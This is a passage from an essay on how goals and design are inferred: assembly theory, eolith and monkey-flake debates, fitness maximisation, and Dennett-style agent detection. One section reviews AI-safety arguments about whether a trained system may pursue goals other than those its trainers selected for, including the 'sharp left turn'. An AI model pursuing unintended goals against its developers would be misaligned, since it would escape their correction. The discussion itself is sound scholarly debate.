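One could also reasonably say that different kinds of object need different thresholds, but this would make the test much less useful. Marshall and colleagues had hoped to recognise life whatever elements it was made of. If each class of molecule has its own threshold, we have to find out what lifeless chemistry can produce in that class before we can use the test, and on another planet we may not know. Hazen and colleagues similarly argue that a test restricted to organic molecules can't be the only test for unfamiliar life. They still think the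 basic idea may be right. None of the clusters they examined reached 25, while some biological molecules go well beyond that, so minerals may have a higher limit.

### Would a ZIP file do as well?

Other critics say the index just renames an existing measure. ZIP compression shortens a text by replacing each repeated stretch with a reference to its earlier occurrence, much as we reused AN in BANANA. *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression* (2024) therefore treats the index as a rough estimate of an object's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it.

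Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues (2024), in *On the salient limitations of the methods of assembly theory*, applied several standard compression methods to the data from 2021. Across 99 molecules, the results of one common method correlated at 0.87 with the assembly index. For 18 of the mixed samples, even run-length encoding, which just records how many times a symbol occurs in a row, correlated with it at 0.90. They conclude that such methods separate living from non-living samples at least as well as the assembly index does.

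Eighteen samples are too few to rank the methods with confidence, but the result does undermine the claim that the assembly index has a special connection with life. Sharma and colleagues defend it by arguing that no procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object, and that a computer program has nothing in common with the way a molecule forms. The first point doesn't count against a ZIP program, which always gives an answer. *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity* maintains that assembly adds something new to the existing measures. The most plausible addition is the number of copies, but one could just as easily count copies and use a compression program for the rest.

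Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, compare the index with two older scores of molecular complexity. One of these, the Bertz score, is about 1,000 for a molecule of fused carbon rings that occurs in meteorites. Molecules with that score typically have an assembly index of about 15, but this one has an index of only 6 because its structure is so repetitive. The index does better here, because a test for life should not give a positive result for a meteorite. They also report that using the older scores instead would give false positives in 17% to 32% of cases. This is less convincing, because all the molecules in that comparison came from a database of natural products, so a "false positive" was only a molecule on which the scores disagreed.

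Rutter and colleagues mainly wanted to estimate the assembly index using the simpler mass spectrometers that some planned space missions will carry. Unlike the one used in 2021, these instruments lack separate stages for selecting a molecule and then breaking it. The team trained a machine-learning model on a database of 32,603 molecules to predict the index from this simpler data. Its average squared relative error was 0.04, compared with 0.12 for the best simple formula. The model tends to underestimate high values, which makes false alarms less likely. However, it is sensitive to the instrument's settings. In simulated data, its error almost doubled when the team trained it on high-energy collisions and tested it on low-energy ones.

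This could make the index easier to estimate on Saturn's moon Titan, but it doesn't explain what a high value means. To interpret high values, Rutter and colleagues rely on the threshold of about 15 from 2021. They also found that the molecules in a general chemical database, which includes many synthetic drugs, tend to have a higher index than natural products of the same size. Reusing parts lowers the index, and living things do this all the time.

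### Where the threshold comes from

Cronin and Walker (2026), in *The Physics of Causation*, try to show mathematically that there must be a threshold. They take up Paley's question about the watch and ask how we could know that Taxol is the product of a long evolution if we didn't know how it was made. *Assembly Spaces* (2026) describes the threshold as the point above which nothing can be common without life.

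Suppose a sample contains N_T objects, and each joining step can lead in b new directions. If the process has no preference among them, the objects spread out over more and more kinds. The expected number of copies of any one kind shrinks by a factor of 1 + b at every step, and eventually falls below M, the smallest number the instrument can detect. The highest index we could observe without selection is then

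a_M = ln(N_T / M) / ln(1 + b) − 1

rounded down to a whole number. With 10^20 molecules, a detection limit of 10,000 copies and b = 12, this gives 13. But Cronin and Walker chose 12 because it gives 13, the highest value they accept for the lifeless samples of 2021. The formula therefore can't confirm the threshold. It can only extend it to larger amounts of matter. For a single copy to be likely somewhere, they estimate a limit of about 20 for a laboratory sample of 10^23 molecules, 44 for as many molecules as there are atoms in the Earth, and 71 for as many as there are atoms in the observable universe.

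These figures also show why the number of copies matters. Taxol has an index of 23, so by this estimate one molecule of it might well form by accident in a planet's worth of lifeless material, but a gram of yew bark contains about 10^16 taxol molecules.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the process is unbiased. Real chemistry is biased, since some reactions are fast and others hardly happen. If those biases had the same effect as reducing b from 12 to 4, the threshold for the same sample and instrument would rise from 13 to 21, the value for the ilmajokite cluster. Cronin and Walker consider their estimate cautious because large molecules can react in more ways than small ones. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show how strongly a lifeless environment might favour particular reactions. They leave out such probabilities because including them would mean making assumptions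 about the environment, but the baseline has to describe that environment.

Like Wong and colleagues, they also define selection very broadly, as any narrowing of a set of options to those that persist. On this definition whatever lasts has been selected, so the mineral clusters would be consistent with the claim that complex objects in many copies require selection. But the clusters would still be an objection to the claim that such objects require life, and a space probe would be looking for life.

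### Stones that chipped themselves

Archaeologists face a simpler version of the same problem, because they only have to work out who or what hit the stone. To make a flake, a toolmaker strikes a piece of flint near its edge with another stone. The flake usually keeps part of the struck surface, called the *platform*, with a swelling just below it and ripples spreading outwards. It leaves a hollow scar on the flint. Flint breaks this way when anything strikes it hard near an edge, including a boulder in a river.

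In the 1880s Benjamin Harrison, a grocer in Kent, collected brown flints with chipped edges from ancient gravels on the high ground near his village. He believed people had chipped them long before anyone made hand-axes. The eminent geologist Joseph Prestwich supported him, and the stones became known as *eoliths*, from the Greek for "dawn stones". James Reid Moir later made similar claims for flints from beneath the Red Crag, a deposit in eastern England that is more than two million years old. Supporters thought the chipping was too regular to be accidental and pointed out how well a notched flint would scrape a stick.

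The most effective reply was to find places where eoliths formed without anyone making them. In 1905 the French palaeontologist Marcellin Boule described a cement works at Mantes, near Paris, where machines churned chalk in water. Flints in the chalk knocked against one another and came out looking like eoliths. Five years later the archaeologist Henri Breuil reported chipped flints from sands more than 50 million years old, far too early for any toolmaker. Some of the flakes still lay against the stones they had come from, because the weight of the ground had split them off.

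These discoveries showed that eoliths could be natural, but not how to recognise a natural one. In *The Differences between Natural and Human Flaking on Prehistoric Flint Implements* (1939), Alfred Barnes proposed measuring the angle between the platform and the scar left by the flake. A toolmaker needs an edge sharper than a right angle, because blows on a blunter one are hard to control. Rivers and moving soil do not select for sharp angles. Barnes found that no more than a quarter of the angles in collections of undoubted tools were 90 degrees or more, while the share was much larger in naturally broken stones. The eoliths looked natural by this test.

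The test works on collections because a single angle is weak evidence. Suppose 20% of the angles on made stones are obtuse, compared with 60% on natural ones. An acute angle is then only twice as likely on a made stone as on a natural one. But a set of 20 stones with just four obtuse angles is about 800 times as likely if the stones were made, provided that they are independent.

The way the 20 stones were chosen also matters. Many natural flakes have acute angles, so a collector who picks out the ones that look like tools from thousands of broken flints will end up with a collection that passes the test. The collector has then done the selecting, like the man who built his house from rocks that happened to fit. Barnes's limit can also make real tools look natural, because people who smash a pebble on an anvil produce more obtuse angles than those who strike flakes from an edge. This complicated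 the dispute over Calico in California, where the archaeologist Louis Leakey thought he had found extremely old tools. Louis Payen applied Barnes's test to them in 1982 and concluded that they were natural.

Archaeologists therefore rely on the surroundings as well as the stone. They are more confident if the stones lie in fine silt, where no current was strong enough to break them, or if the rock comes from elsewhere. It also helps if the flakes fit back together. At Lokalalei in Kenya, Anne Delagnes and Hélène Roche put flakes back onto stones that toolmakers had worked about 2.3 million years ago. As they describe in *Late Pliocene hominid knapping skills* (2005), the makers had struck dozens of flakes from some of these stones while keeping the edge at a workable angle, which a river would be very unlikely to do.

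### Flakes that nobody wanted

All these tests are meant to separate toolmakers from natural forces, and they are less useful for separating toolmakers from animals that hit stones together for some other reason.

In *Wild monkeys flake stone tools* (2016), Tomos Proffitt and colleagues described capuchin monkeys in Serra da Capivara National Park in Brazil that pound cobbles against other cobbles set in a rock face, breaking pieces off the stones. The monkeys often lick or sniff the dust. Nobody is sure why, though they may be after minerals or lichen. The researchers examined 111 broken stones, some collected just after the monkeys had used them and others found on the ground or in excavations. About half of the flakes had the kind of fracture that archaeologists associate with deliberate toolmaking, and some stones had lost several flakes from the same edge. The monkeys sometimes picked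 up a broken hammer and went on pounding with it, but nobody saw them cut anything with a flake.

Long-tailed macaques in Thailand do something similar when they crack oil palm nuts. They put a nut on one stone and hit it with another, and when they miss, the blow can break flakes off the stones. In *Wild macaques challenge the origin of intentional tool production* (2023), Proffitt and colleagues studied 1,119 flakes and broken pieces from 40 nut-cracking sites. Many fell within the range of stones from some of the earliest known human sites in East Africa. Barnes's angle is unlikely to help much here, because a monkey's missed blow can land on a sharp edge just as a toolmaker's does.

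The monkey studies don't show that monkeys' relatives made all the early tools by accident. An individual flake can resemble a tool even if the whole collection does not, and neither study found monkeys working a stone systematically, as the toolmakers at Lokalalei did. The findings cast more doubt on human toolmaking at sites with only simple flakes and little other evidence of people.

Pedra Furada, a rock shelter in the same Brazilian park as the capuchins, is one of these. Niède Guidon and her colleagues reported finding stone tools there up to about 50,000 years old, from long before most archaeologists believe people reached the Americas. In *On a Pleistocene human occupation at Pedra Furada, Brazil* (1994), David Meltzer, James Adovasio and Tom Dillehay suggested that the tools were cobbles that had fallen from a clifftop about 100 metres up and broken when they landed. So many cobbles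 must have fallen over tens of thousands of years that only a small share would need to break in the right way. Guidon's team rejected this explanation.

In 2022 Agustín Agnolín and Federico Agnolín argued for a third possibility, that capuchins could have made the oldest stones at Pedra Furada and other sites in the area. Eric Boëda and colleagues, who have excavated there, still think that people made them, and have described one 24,000-year-old stone from a nearby site as a deliberately shaped tool. If the stones are too simple to tell whether people, monkeys or a cliff produced them, archaeologists will need other evidence, such as hearths or stones from far away.

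The minerals and the macaques show two ways a test can fail. Marshall and colleagues set their threshold just above the highest value in their lifeless samples, so a wider range of samples could raise it, as Boule's cement works did for eoliths. More samples of natural breakage wouldn't help with the macaques. An archaeologist who concludes from a macaque's flake that an animal struck one stone with another for a purpose is right, but would be wrong to assume that the purpose was to make the flake, because the macaque only wanted to open a nut.

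Proffitt and colleagues suggest that our ancestors could have begun making flakes on purpose after producing them by accident while pounding food. In *What can lithics tell us about hominin technology's 'primordial soup'?* (2025), Metin Eren and colleagues propose instead that our ancestors used naturally sharp stones before they learned to make their own. In that case, a cut mark on an old bone would show that somebody wanted a sharp edge, but not that they had made one. Flakes alone show only that something broke the stone. The best evidence for a toolmaker is cut-marked bones found together with a series of flakes that fit back onto the same stone.

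## Whether natural selection has a goal

Biologists often write about natural selection as if it had a goal. A 1992 textbook is based on the assumption that "natural selection maximizes some measure of fitness", and much research on animal behaviour starts from something similar. Population geneticists, who study how the frequencies of genes change, tend to reject the assumption. In *Fitness maximization*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch quotes one of them, A. W. F. Edwards, who thinks it misleading to describe evolution as a process that tends to increase fitness.

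The two groups disagree partly because they often mean the fitness of different things. Fitness is roughly success in reproduction, and genes, organisms and whole populations can all have it.

A gene's fitness is how fast its copies multiply compared with other versions of the same gene, which geneticists call *alleles*.

An organism's fitness is the number of offspring it has. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton widened this to *inclusive fitness*, because animals also affect how many offspring their relatives have. Inclusive fitness leaves out the offspring an animal has only because others helped it, and adds the extra offspring it helps its relatives have, weighted by how closely related they are. The weight for a full sibling is a half, so a bird that raises one chick fewer to help its full sister raise three more gains half a unit of inclusive fitness (½ × 3 − 1).

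A population's *mean fitness* is the average number of offspring per individual.

On the cold hillside, a gene for thick fleeces may well raise all three. If they always rose together, it wouldn't matter much which one we called the target of natural selection.

### Two equations

In 1970 George Price published an equation that keeps account of how any gene's frequency changes from one generation to the next. Suppose individual i carries the gene at frequency pᵢ (0, ½ or 1 in an animal with two copies of each gene) and contributes wᵢ eggs or sperm to the next generation. If the gene's frequency among those eggs or sperm differs from its frequency in the parent, call the difference Δpᵢ. The change in the average frequency is then

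Δp̄ = [Cov(w, p) + E(w × Δp)] / w̄

A bar and E both denote an average over the population. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of the gene tend to have more offspring. The other term is zero unless parents pass on the gene at a different rate from the one at which they carry it.

Suppose half of a flock has two copies of a gene and contributes three eggs or sperm each, while the other half has no copies and contributes one each. The covariance is 0.5 and average fitness is 2, so the gene's frequency rises by 0.25, from a half to three quarters. Counting confirms this, since three out of every four eggs and sperm carry the gene. The equation is true of any population because it only rearranges the definition of an average. Grafen (2008) concedes in *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization* that it is somewhat dry, like bookkeeping. But it holds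 for every gene at once, and for any score that adds up the effects of several genes.

R. A. Fisher had already published a more famous result in 1930, his *fundamental theorem of natural selection*. It uses the *average effect* of an allele, which is roughly how much fitness would change if we gave a random individual one more copy. More exactly, we predict each individual's fitness by adding up one number for each allele it carries, and choose the numbers that make the squared errors as small as possible. The *additive genetic variance* is the part of the variation in fitness that these predictions capture. For one gene, and for generations that don't overlap, the theorem is

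2 Σ (Pᵢ′ − Pᵢ) βᵢ = additive genetic variance in fitness / mean fitness

where Pᵢ and Pᵢ′ are the frequencies of allele i before and after selection, and βᵢ is its average effect before selection.

A variance can't be negative, so the left-hand side can't be either. Many biologists concluded that natural selection can never lower a population's mean fitness. This suited a picture that Sewall Wright had proposed in 1932, in which populations climb towards the peaks of a landscape whose height is mean fitness. But the total change in mean fitness is

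2 Σ (Pᵢ′βᵢ′ − Pᵢβᵢ)

and this includes the new average effects, βᵢ′. Fisher's theorem covers only the part of the change that we would see if the average effects stayed as they were. Price pointed this out in 1972, after four decades in which mathematicians had mostly thought the theorem false or only approximately true.

Fisher opposed Wright's reading and had constructed an example in which mean fitness falls. It is still unclear what he thought the theorem did show. Birch says Fisher never regarded it as a maximisation principle, whereas Grafen is certain Fisher thought it had something to do with optimisation. They could both be right if Fisher was thinking of the design of individual organisms and not the population's mean fitness.

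### Selection that makes everyone worse off

Suppose animals meet in pairs, and each either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each has three offspring. If one defects, the defector has five and the cooperator none. If both defect, they have one each. Offspring behave like their single parent, and animals meet at random. When a fraction x of the population cooperates, the average numbers of offspring are:

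- 3x for a cooperator
- 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x for a defector
- 1 + 3x − x² for the population as a whole

A defector always has 1 + x more offspring than a cooperator, so defectors increase until no cooperators are left. Mean fitness falls throughout, from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when nobody does. The model includes no mutation or bad luck, so natural selection alone causes the decline.

Fisher's theorem is true even here. When half of the animals cooperate, cooperators have 1.5 offspring each and defectors have 3, so the mean is 2.25 and the variance is 0.5625. The theorem gives a gain of 0.5625 / 2.25 = 0.25. Two thirds of the next generation are defectors, and if each type still had as many offspring as before, the mean would rise by that amount, to 2.5. But because there are now fewer cooperators to exploit, cooperators have only 1 offspring each and defectors about 2.33, so the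 mean falls to 1.89.

In 2008 the philosopher Samir Okasha suggested reading the theorem as a statement about what natural selection does in a constant environment, counting the other genes in the population as part of that environment. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, replies that this helps very little. Natural selection works by changing gene frequencies, so if the average effects depend on those frequencies, it can't act while this "environment" stays constant. This is clearly right for the cooperators, since the spread of defectors ruins the environment for everyone.

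Mean fitness can also fall without any social behaviour. In 1964 the statistician P. A. P. Moran described a two-gene model in which mean fitness declines under natural selection and the population settles far from any fitness peak. Sex reshuffles genes in each generation, so an allele that helped a parent may do harm in the combination its offspring inherits. Mean fitness reliably rises in the simplest models, where a single gene affects survival, animals mate at random and each genotype's fitness is fixed. But Birch says that if any of these assumptions is relaxed, the rise is no longer guaranteed. Some populations even settle at a local minimum of mean fitness.

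Mean fitness is therefore a poor candidate for what natural selection optimises. Grafen agrees, but doesn't think this is a problem for biologists who study animals in the field, because they were never talking about mean fitness. They ask why an animal has eyes of a certain shape or chooses a certain mate. These are things that can vary for an individual animal, unlike a gene frequency, which belongs to the population. In the example, defecting is the best thing an individual can do, whatever the others do.

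### Organisms that act as if they had a goal

Grafen's *Formal Darwinism* project tries to turn this into mathematics. It takes from economics the idea of an *optimisation programme*, which consists of a set X of options and a quantity to maximise. For an animal, X is the set of possible bodies or behaviours, and the quantity is its fitness or, where animals affect one another, its inclusive fitness. Grafen then proves links between this programme and the Price equation. As Birch reports them, they are roughly these:

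1. If every individual has the best option in X, no gene's frequency is expected to change, and no other option in X would spread if it appeared.
2. If all individuals do equally well but could do better, no gene's frequency is expected to change, but some other option would spread.
3. If individuals differ in fitness, each gene's frequency changes by its covariance with fitness, and at least one possible gene changes in frequency.
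4. If no possible gene would change in frequency and no other option would spread, every individual has the best option in X.

The proofs assume that there is no mutation and that parents pass on their genes fairly. If the links meant that natural selection brings organisms to their best option, organisms would come to act as if they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness.

Sickle-cell anaemia shows why many philosophers and biologists don't accept this last step. One copy of the sickle-cell allele protects people from malaria, while two copies cause a severe disease. Suppose that, in a region with a lot of malaria, people with no copy have 90% as many surviving children as people with one copy, and people with two copies have 20% as many. The frequencies settle when one allele in nine is the sickle-cell version. About 79% of people then have no copy, 20% have one and 1% have two.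 About four fifths of the population will always lack the fittest combination, because parents with one copy each can also have children with none or two.

The links hold in this case only because of the phrase "possible gene". Nobody carries an allele that protects against malaria without causing anaemia, but such an allele is conceivable and would spread, so Grafen doesn't count the population as at rest. He does count a population as at rest if everyone has exactly one copy of the sickle-cell allele, since everyone then has the best option. Yet a quarter of the next generation would have two copies, and mean fitness would drop from 1 to about 0.78. Grafen points out these cases himself and admits that this treatment of them looks evasive.

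Okasha and Paternotte (2014), in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, conclude that the links don't support field biologists' assumption that genetic obstacles like this one are rare. The links would be true even if such obstacles were everywhere. They also hold whatever X contains. If development allows only two shapes of eye, both bad, an animal with the less bad shape has the best option. Novick argues similarly in *One Kind of Adaptationism* that selection can explain why a trait beat the available alternatives, but not why it evolved instead of alternatives that never appeared.

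Other critics question whether fitness is the quantity that selection maximises. Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, doubts that selection maximises anything closely related to fitness when fitness depends on how common each type is. In *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, Lehmann and Rousset find that one can always define a quantity that individuals act as if they were maximising, but that it is the same as fitness only if the effects of different individuals' traits simply add up.

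The biologist Peter Hammerstein offers a different defence of the field biologists, based on mutation. He compares a population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its last one. The sickle-cell population is at a temporary stop, and it will move on if a mutation gives protection without the anaemia. At the last stop, every individual does as well as it can given what the others do. But a population may stay at a temporary stop for a very long time, and the environment may change before it moves on.

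Birch thinks that field biologists are therefore making a bet, and that this is fine as long as they use it to generate hypotheses and then test them. That seems fair, and the bet has often paid off. But their evidence that a particular animal maximises its fitness comes from studying that animal, and no theorem about natural selection could replace it.

### Genes against their organisms

Grafen's assumption that parents pass on their genes fairly usually holds. An animal with two different alleles of a gene puts each into about half of its eggs or sperm. But some alleles get into more than half, which biologists call *meiotic drive*. A male house mouse that carries one copy of a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype often passes it to nine tenths or more of his offspring. Males with two copies either die before birth or are sterile.

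A driving allele can spread even if it harms everyone who carries it. Suppose it gets into 90% of a carrier's offspring instead of 50%, and carriers have 30% fewer offspring. While it is rare, the number of its copies changes each generation by a factor of

(0.9 / 0.5) × 0.7 = 1.26

If a second copy does no further harm, the allele will eventually replace its alternatives, and every animal will have 30% fewer offspring than its ancestors did. In the Price equation, the covariance is negative because carriers reproduce less, but the second term, which Grafen's proofs set to zero, is positive and larger in magnitude. So the gene's fitness goes up while that of the organisms and the population goes down.

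Something similar happens in plants that produce both pollen and seeds. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply it with energy, have some genes of their own, and in most plants only the seeds pass these on. A mitochondrial gene that stops the plant making pollen is therefore passed on just as often, or more often if the plant makes more seeds as a result. The plant's other genes lose the copies that pollen would have passed on.

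Okasha uses such conflicts to work out when it makes sense to treat an organism as an agent with a goal. Wilson explains in a review that Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* separates two habits that biologists easily confuse. One is to treat the product of natural selection as an agent, as when we say that a cactus has spines to keep animals from eating it. The other is to treat the process as an agent, as when people say that Mother Nature chose the spines.

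Okasha thinks the first habit is often justified, as long as the organism has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its own fitness. A cactus largely meets this condition, but a plant with a mitochondrial gene for male sterility doesn't, at least in its flowers. We understand the sterility better by treating the gene as the agent. *The gene's-eye view, major transitions and the formal darwinism project* (2014) proposes that we should always treat genes as the maximisers. On this view, an organism has adaptations of its own only to the extent that its genes have the same interests.

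Wilson objects that unity of purpose comes in degrees. People have conflicting desires and are still agents, so a plant with one gene in conflict with the rest could be an agent too. We might even say that the plant tolerates its sterility. The objection is a reasonable criticism of the wording of Okasha's condition, which would exclude nearly every organism if taken strictly. But it gives no reason to say that the plant is sterile for its own benefit, which is the mistake Okasha wants to prevent.

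Treating natural selection as an agent is harder to justify. The shepherd chooses which sheep breed, with the aim of getting heavier fleeces. If we imagine a similar chooser on the hillside, we have to say what it wants. It can't want mean fitness, because selection can favour defectors that lower it, and it can't want fit organisms, because selection can favour driving alleles that harm their carriers. The success of genes fits both cases better. But each allele succeeds at the expense of its rivals, so the success of genes is closer to the score in a competition than to a goal that a single agent could have.

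### Reasons that nobody has

Daniel Dennett, who disputed Gould and Lewontin's account of the spandrels, thought we should still talk about reasons here. A newly hatched common cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. It is blind, has never seen a cuckoo do this, and surely has no idea why it does so. Yet there is a reason for it. With the other eggs gone, the foster parents will bring all the food to the cuckoo. Dennett called this a *free-floating rationale*, a reason that explains why a behaviour exists although neither the animal nor anything else has ever represented that reason.

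Cuckoos that pushed out eggs left more descendants. The reason for this behaviour adds to that history by identifying what it has in common with separate histories. Young honeyguides, which also grow up in other birds' nests, kill their nest-mates with sharp hooks on their beaks. Their movements, weapons and ancestors differ from the cuckoo's, but the reason is the same, and someone who understood it would know what to look for in another species that lays its eggs in other birds' nests. Dennett seems right that this is real knowledge about the world. Calling it a "reason" is harmless as long as we remember that it belongs to the cuckoo's behaviour and doesn't imply that natural selection had a reason for making cuckoos.

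*The eureka fallacy of optimization* argues that we see optimisation because we look for it, since explanations that involve a purpose give us an especially strong feeling of understanding. One of its examples is the regular curve that word frequencies follow, with a few very common words and a great many rare ones. In the 1950s the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot derived such a curve by assuming that languages optimise efficiency, but Herbert Simon derived a similar one from a random growth process with no purpose. The fit between Mandelbrot's curve and real texts was therefore weak evidence of optimisation. Anyone who explains something by optimisation has to show that optimisation is happening, not just that it would have produced the same result.

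A more radical view is that evolution is just a pattern we observe and doesn't optimise anything. In *The Trials of Life* (2002), the philosophers Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and André Ariew argued that natural selection isn't a force that acts on a population. Animals are born, breed and die for many particular reasons, and "natural selection" is a statistical summary of the results. Someone could also say that gravity optimises clouds of hydrogen to become stars. The prediction would come true, but we would learn nothing from it that we didn't already know from the behaviour of gas.

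This view usefully corrects the idea of Mother Nature, but it doesn't rule out optimisation. Optimisation in the broad sense only has to make good outcomes more likely, and it doesn't have to be a force to do that. Eyes are far more likely to evolve if animals that see better have more offspring than if sight makes no difference. The comparison with gravity also leaves out that selection retains variants because of what they do.

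The critics have a better case when they ask what the ordering is. In *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (1996), Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described a lizard species with three types of male. Orange-throated males take over large territories from blue-throated ones. Yellow-throated males sneak into the orange males' territories and mate with the females there. Blue-throated males guard their mates closely enough to keep the yellow ones away. Each type does well when the type it beats is common, so the mix of types changes in a cycle. No fixed ranking of populations could make every step of the cycle an improvement, because the population would have to rank higher than itself when it returned to its starting mix. Some type does best at any given moment, so selection still pushes in some direction, but that direction depends on the current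 mix. A fixed ordering by weight of fleece works well enough for the sheep on the hillside, at least while the winters stay cold.

### What organisms pursue instead

Even if natural selection had a single, fixed target, the organisms it produced wouldn't need to have it as their goal. People like sugar because, for most of our ancestors' history, sweet things were mostly ripe fruit and honey, and those who sought them out got more energy. The liking stayed when factories began to produce cheap sugar, and it now contributes to obesity and tooth decay. Reproductive success was also the criterion in the cat lineage, but cats show no interest in sugar. Their ancestors lived on meat, and they have a broken copy of a gene for tasting sweetness.

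Contraception is a more striking example, because it affects reproduction directly. Our ancestors' desire for sex usually led to children, whether or not they wanted any. Contraception lets people satisfy that desire without having children, and many use it knowing what this means for their genes. In 1992, the psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers. An animal does what worked for its ancestors in the conditions they lived in. When those conditions change, a trait may no longer have the effect for which it was selected.

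Researchers who worry about AI disagree about whether this counts as a failure. Nate Soares argued in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) that evolution selected our ancestors for genetic fitness alone but didn't produce creatures that care about it. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, and very few men do. Soares and others take this as a warning that a trained system may not pursue what its trainers selected it for. Whether it does is a question about the insides of trained networks.

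Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that evolution failed in this sense but thinks the causes were peculiar to evolution. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in a system's abilities that leaves its original training behind.) Pope estimates that a human brain makes about 1.2 billion small adjustments in a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one small change to the genome. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, but humans pass on some of what they learn through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as the genome. In his view, engineers could repeat evolution's failure only if they built a learner whose own measure of success left out what they wanted, gave it about a billion times as much optimising power as the process that built it, and left it unsupervised.

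This explains well why humans could change their surroundings so much faster than natural selection could adjust their desires. But the gap doesn't depend on culture. Males of one Australian beetle species try to mate with brown beer bottles, which are shiny and dimpled like the females but larger. People made the bottles, but the beetle can make this mistake only because it was already pursuing something brown and shiny rather than offspring.

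Others deny that there was any failure. Jacob Cannell argued in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that humans are an enormous success by evolution's standard, because there are billions of us and fairly few of any other ape. He is right about the numbers so far, but women in more than half of countries now have too few children to replace the population. A large population also doesn't show that anyone was trying to produce one.

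Kaj Sotala made a more basic objection in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). On this view, natural selection favours particular traits, such as thick fleeces or a liking for fruit, and fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. There was never an instruction to care about fitness that humans could have disobeyed. This fits the difficulty of finding one quantity that selection always increases. It also fits the fact that our ancestors couldn't have varied in how much they wanted to spread their genes, since nobody had the concept of a gene until recently.

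Whether the gap is a failure therefore depends on what we expected. A shepherd would be disappointed if he wanted sheep that cared about wool, but not if he only wanted wool, and a hillside has no expectations. The gap exists on all of these accounts and is much older than contraception. It was hard to see while sweet things were nearly always fruit and sex often led to children, because people who wanted sugar and sex would have behaved much like people who wanted descendants.

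## Reading a goal from behaviour

Once sugar is cheap, we would predict different behaviour from someone who wants sugar than from someone who wants descendants. Dennett made prediction the test for whether a thing has goals at all. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will do what its maker built it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without opening the case. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, decide what it probably believes and wants, and predict that it will act accordingly. For Dennett, we are justified in attributing a goal to something when doing so lets us predict its behaviour better than the other methods open to us. Nobody can calculate a chess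 program's next move from the currents in its chips, but the prediction that it will take the queen if that's safe is often right.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares mechanical and goal-based descriptions, using some of Dennett's examples. Saying that a thrown stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws give the whole path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "switch on the heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. A neural network from AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, is at the opposite extreme from the stone. The network can play well without searching ahead, by turning each position directly into a move. A mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is far shorter and still predicts a good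 deal.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that gives an output for each input, and an *agent* by the function it optimises. If both descriptions start with a probability of one half, Bayes' theorem gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Their test case is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle reacts to what is in front of it and to its own last move, which gives 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion different rules. Under the agent hypothesis, it heads for one of the balloons by a shortest route, with occasional mistakes. The likelihood of each hypothesis is an average over all its rules or goals and over different error rates. This averaging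 automatically penalises flexibility, because a hypothesis that could fit almost any path gives each path very little probability.

Orseau and colleagues report the results as −ln P, the negative natural logarithm of the likelihood. A lower value means a better fit, and each extra unit means the path was about 2.7 times less probable under that hypothesis.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
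| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Taking a roundabout route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Changing to another balloon halfway | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moving at random | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The straight path is about 940 times as probable if the triangle is an agent as it is if the triangle is a device. The roundabout path took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet it favours the agent hypothesis by a factor of nearly 100,000, because the balloon was hard to reach and a triangle that simply reacted to walls would hardly ever have got there, even slowly. For the triangle that changed goals, the agent hypothesis does better than the device hypothesis only if it allows for such changes. Otherwise it scores 92.14, which is worse than the device's score.

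The random path favours the device by a factor of about 12, which corresponds to a probability of 92%, but only because the calculation considers just two hypotheses. Predicting that all four directions are equally likely at each of the 100 steps gives a score of 138.6, which is better than the score of either hypothesis.

The other results also depend on which hypotheses are available. Orseau and colleagues argue that the rule "turn right at a wall" explains the path of the triangle in the second row without assuming that it wants anything, including to avoid walls. That seems reasonable, but the only goals their agents could have were balloons, so the calculation never tested a goal of avoiding walls.

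Adding every conceivable device to the list would create a different problem, because a sufficiently complicated device rule can contain a complete planning program and behave exactly like an agent. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the agent hypothesis can never gain an advantage of more than about 1,000 bits, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising rules that take a long time to run, which counts against a hidden planner. They say that any physical system can be described as an agent or as a device, and that the probability depends on what the observer knows and can calculate. They don't claim that there is one correct set of hypotheses.

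### How well does a goal predict?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, develop a score for how well a particular goal predicts behaviour. They call it *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. Suppose a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor, smells that there is cheese at one end, and goes left or right. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a utility function, such as +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
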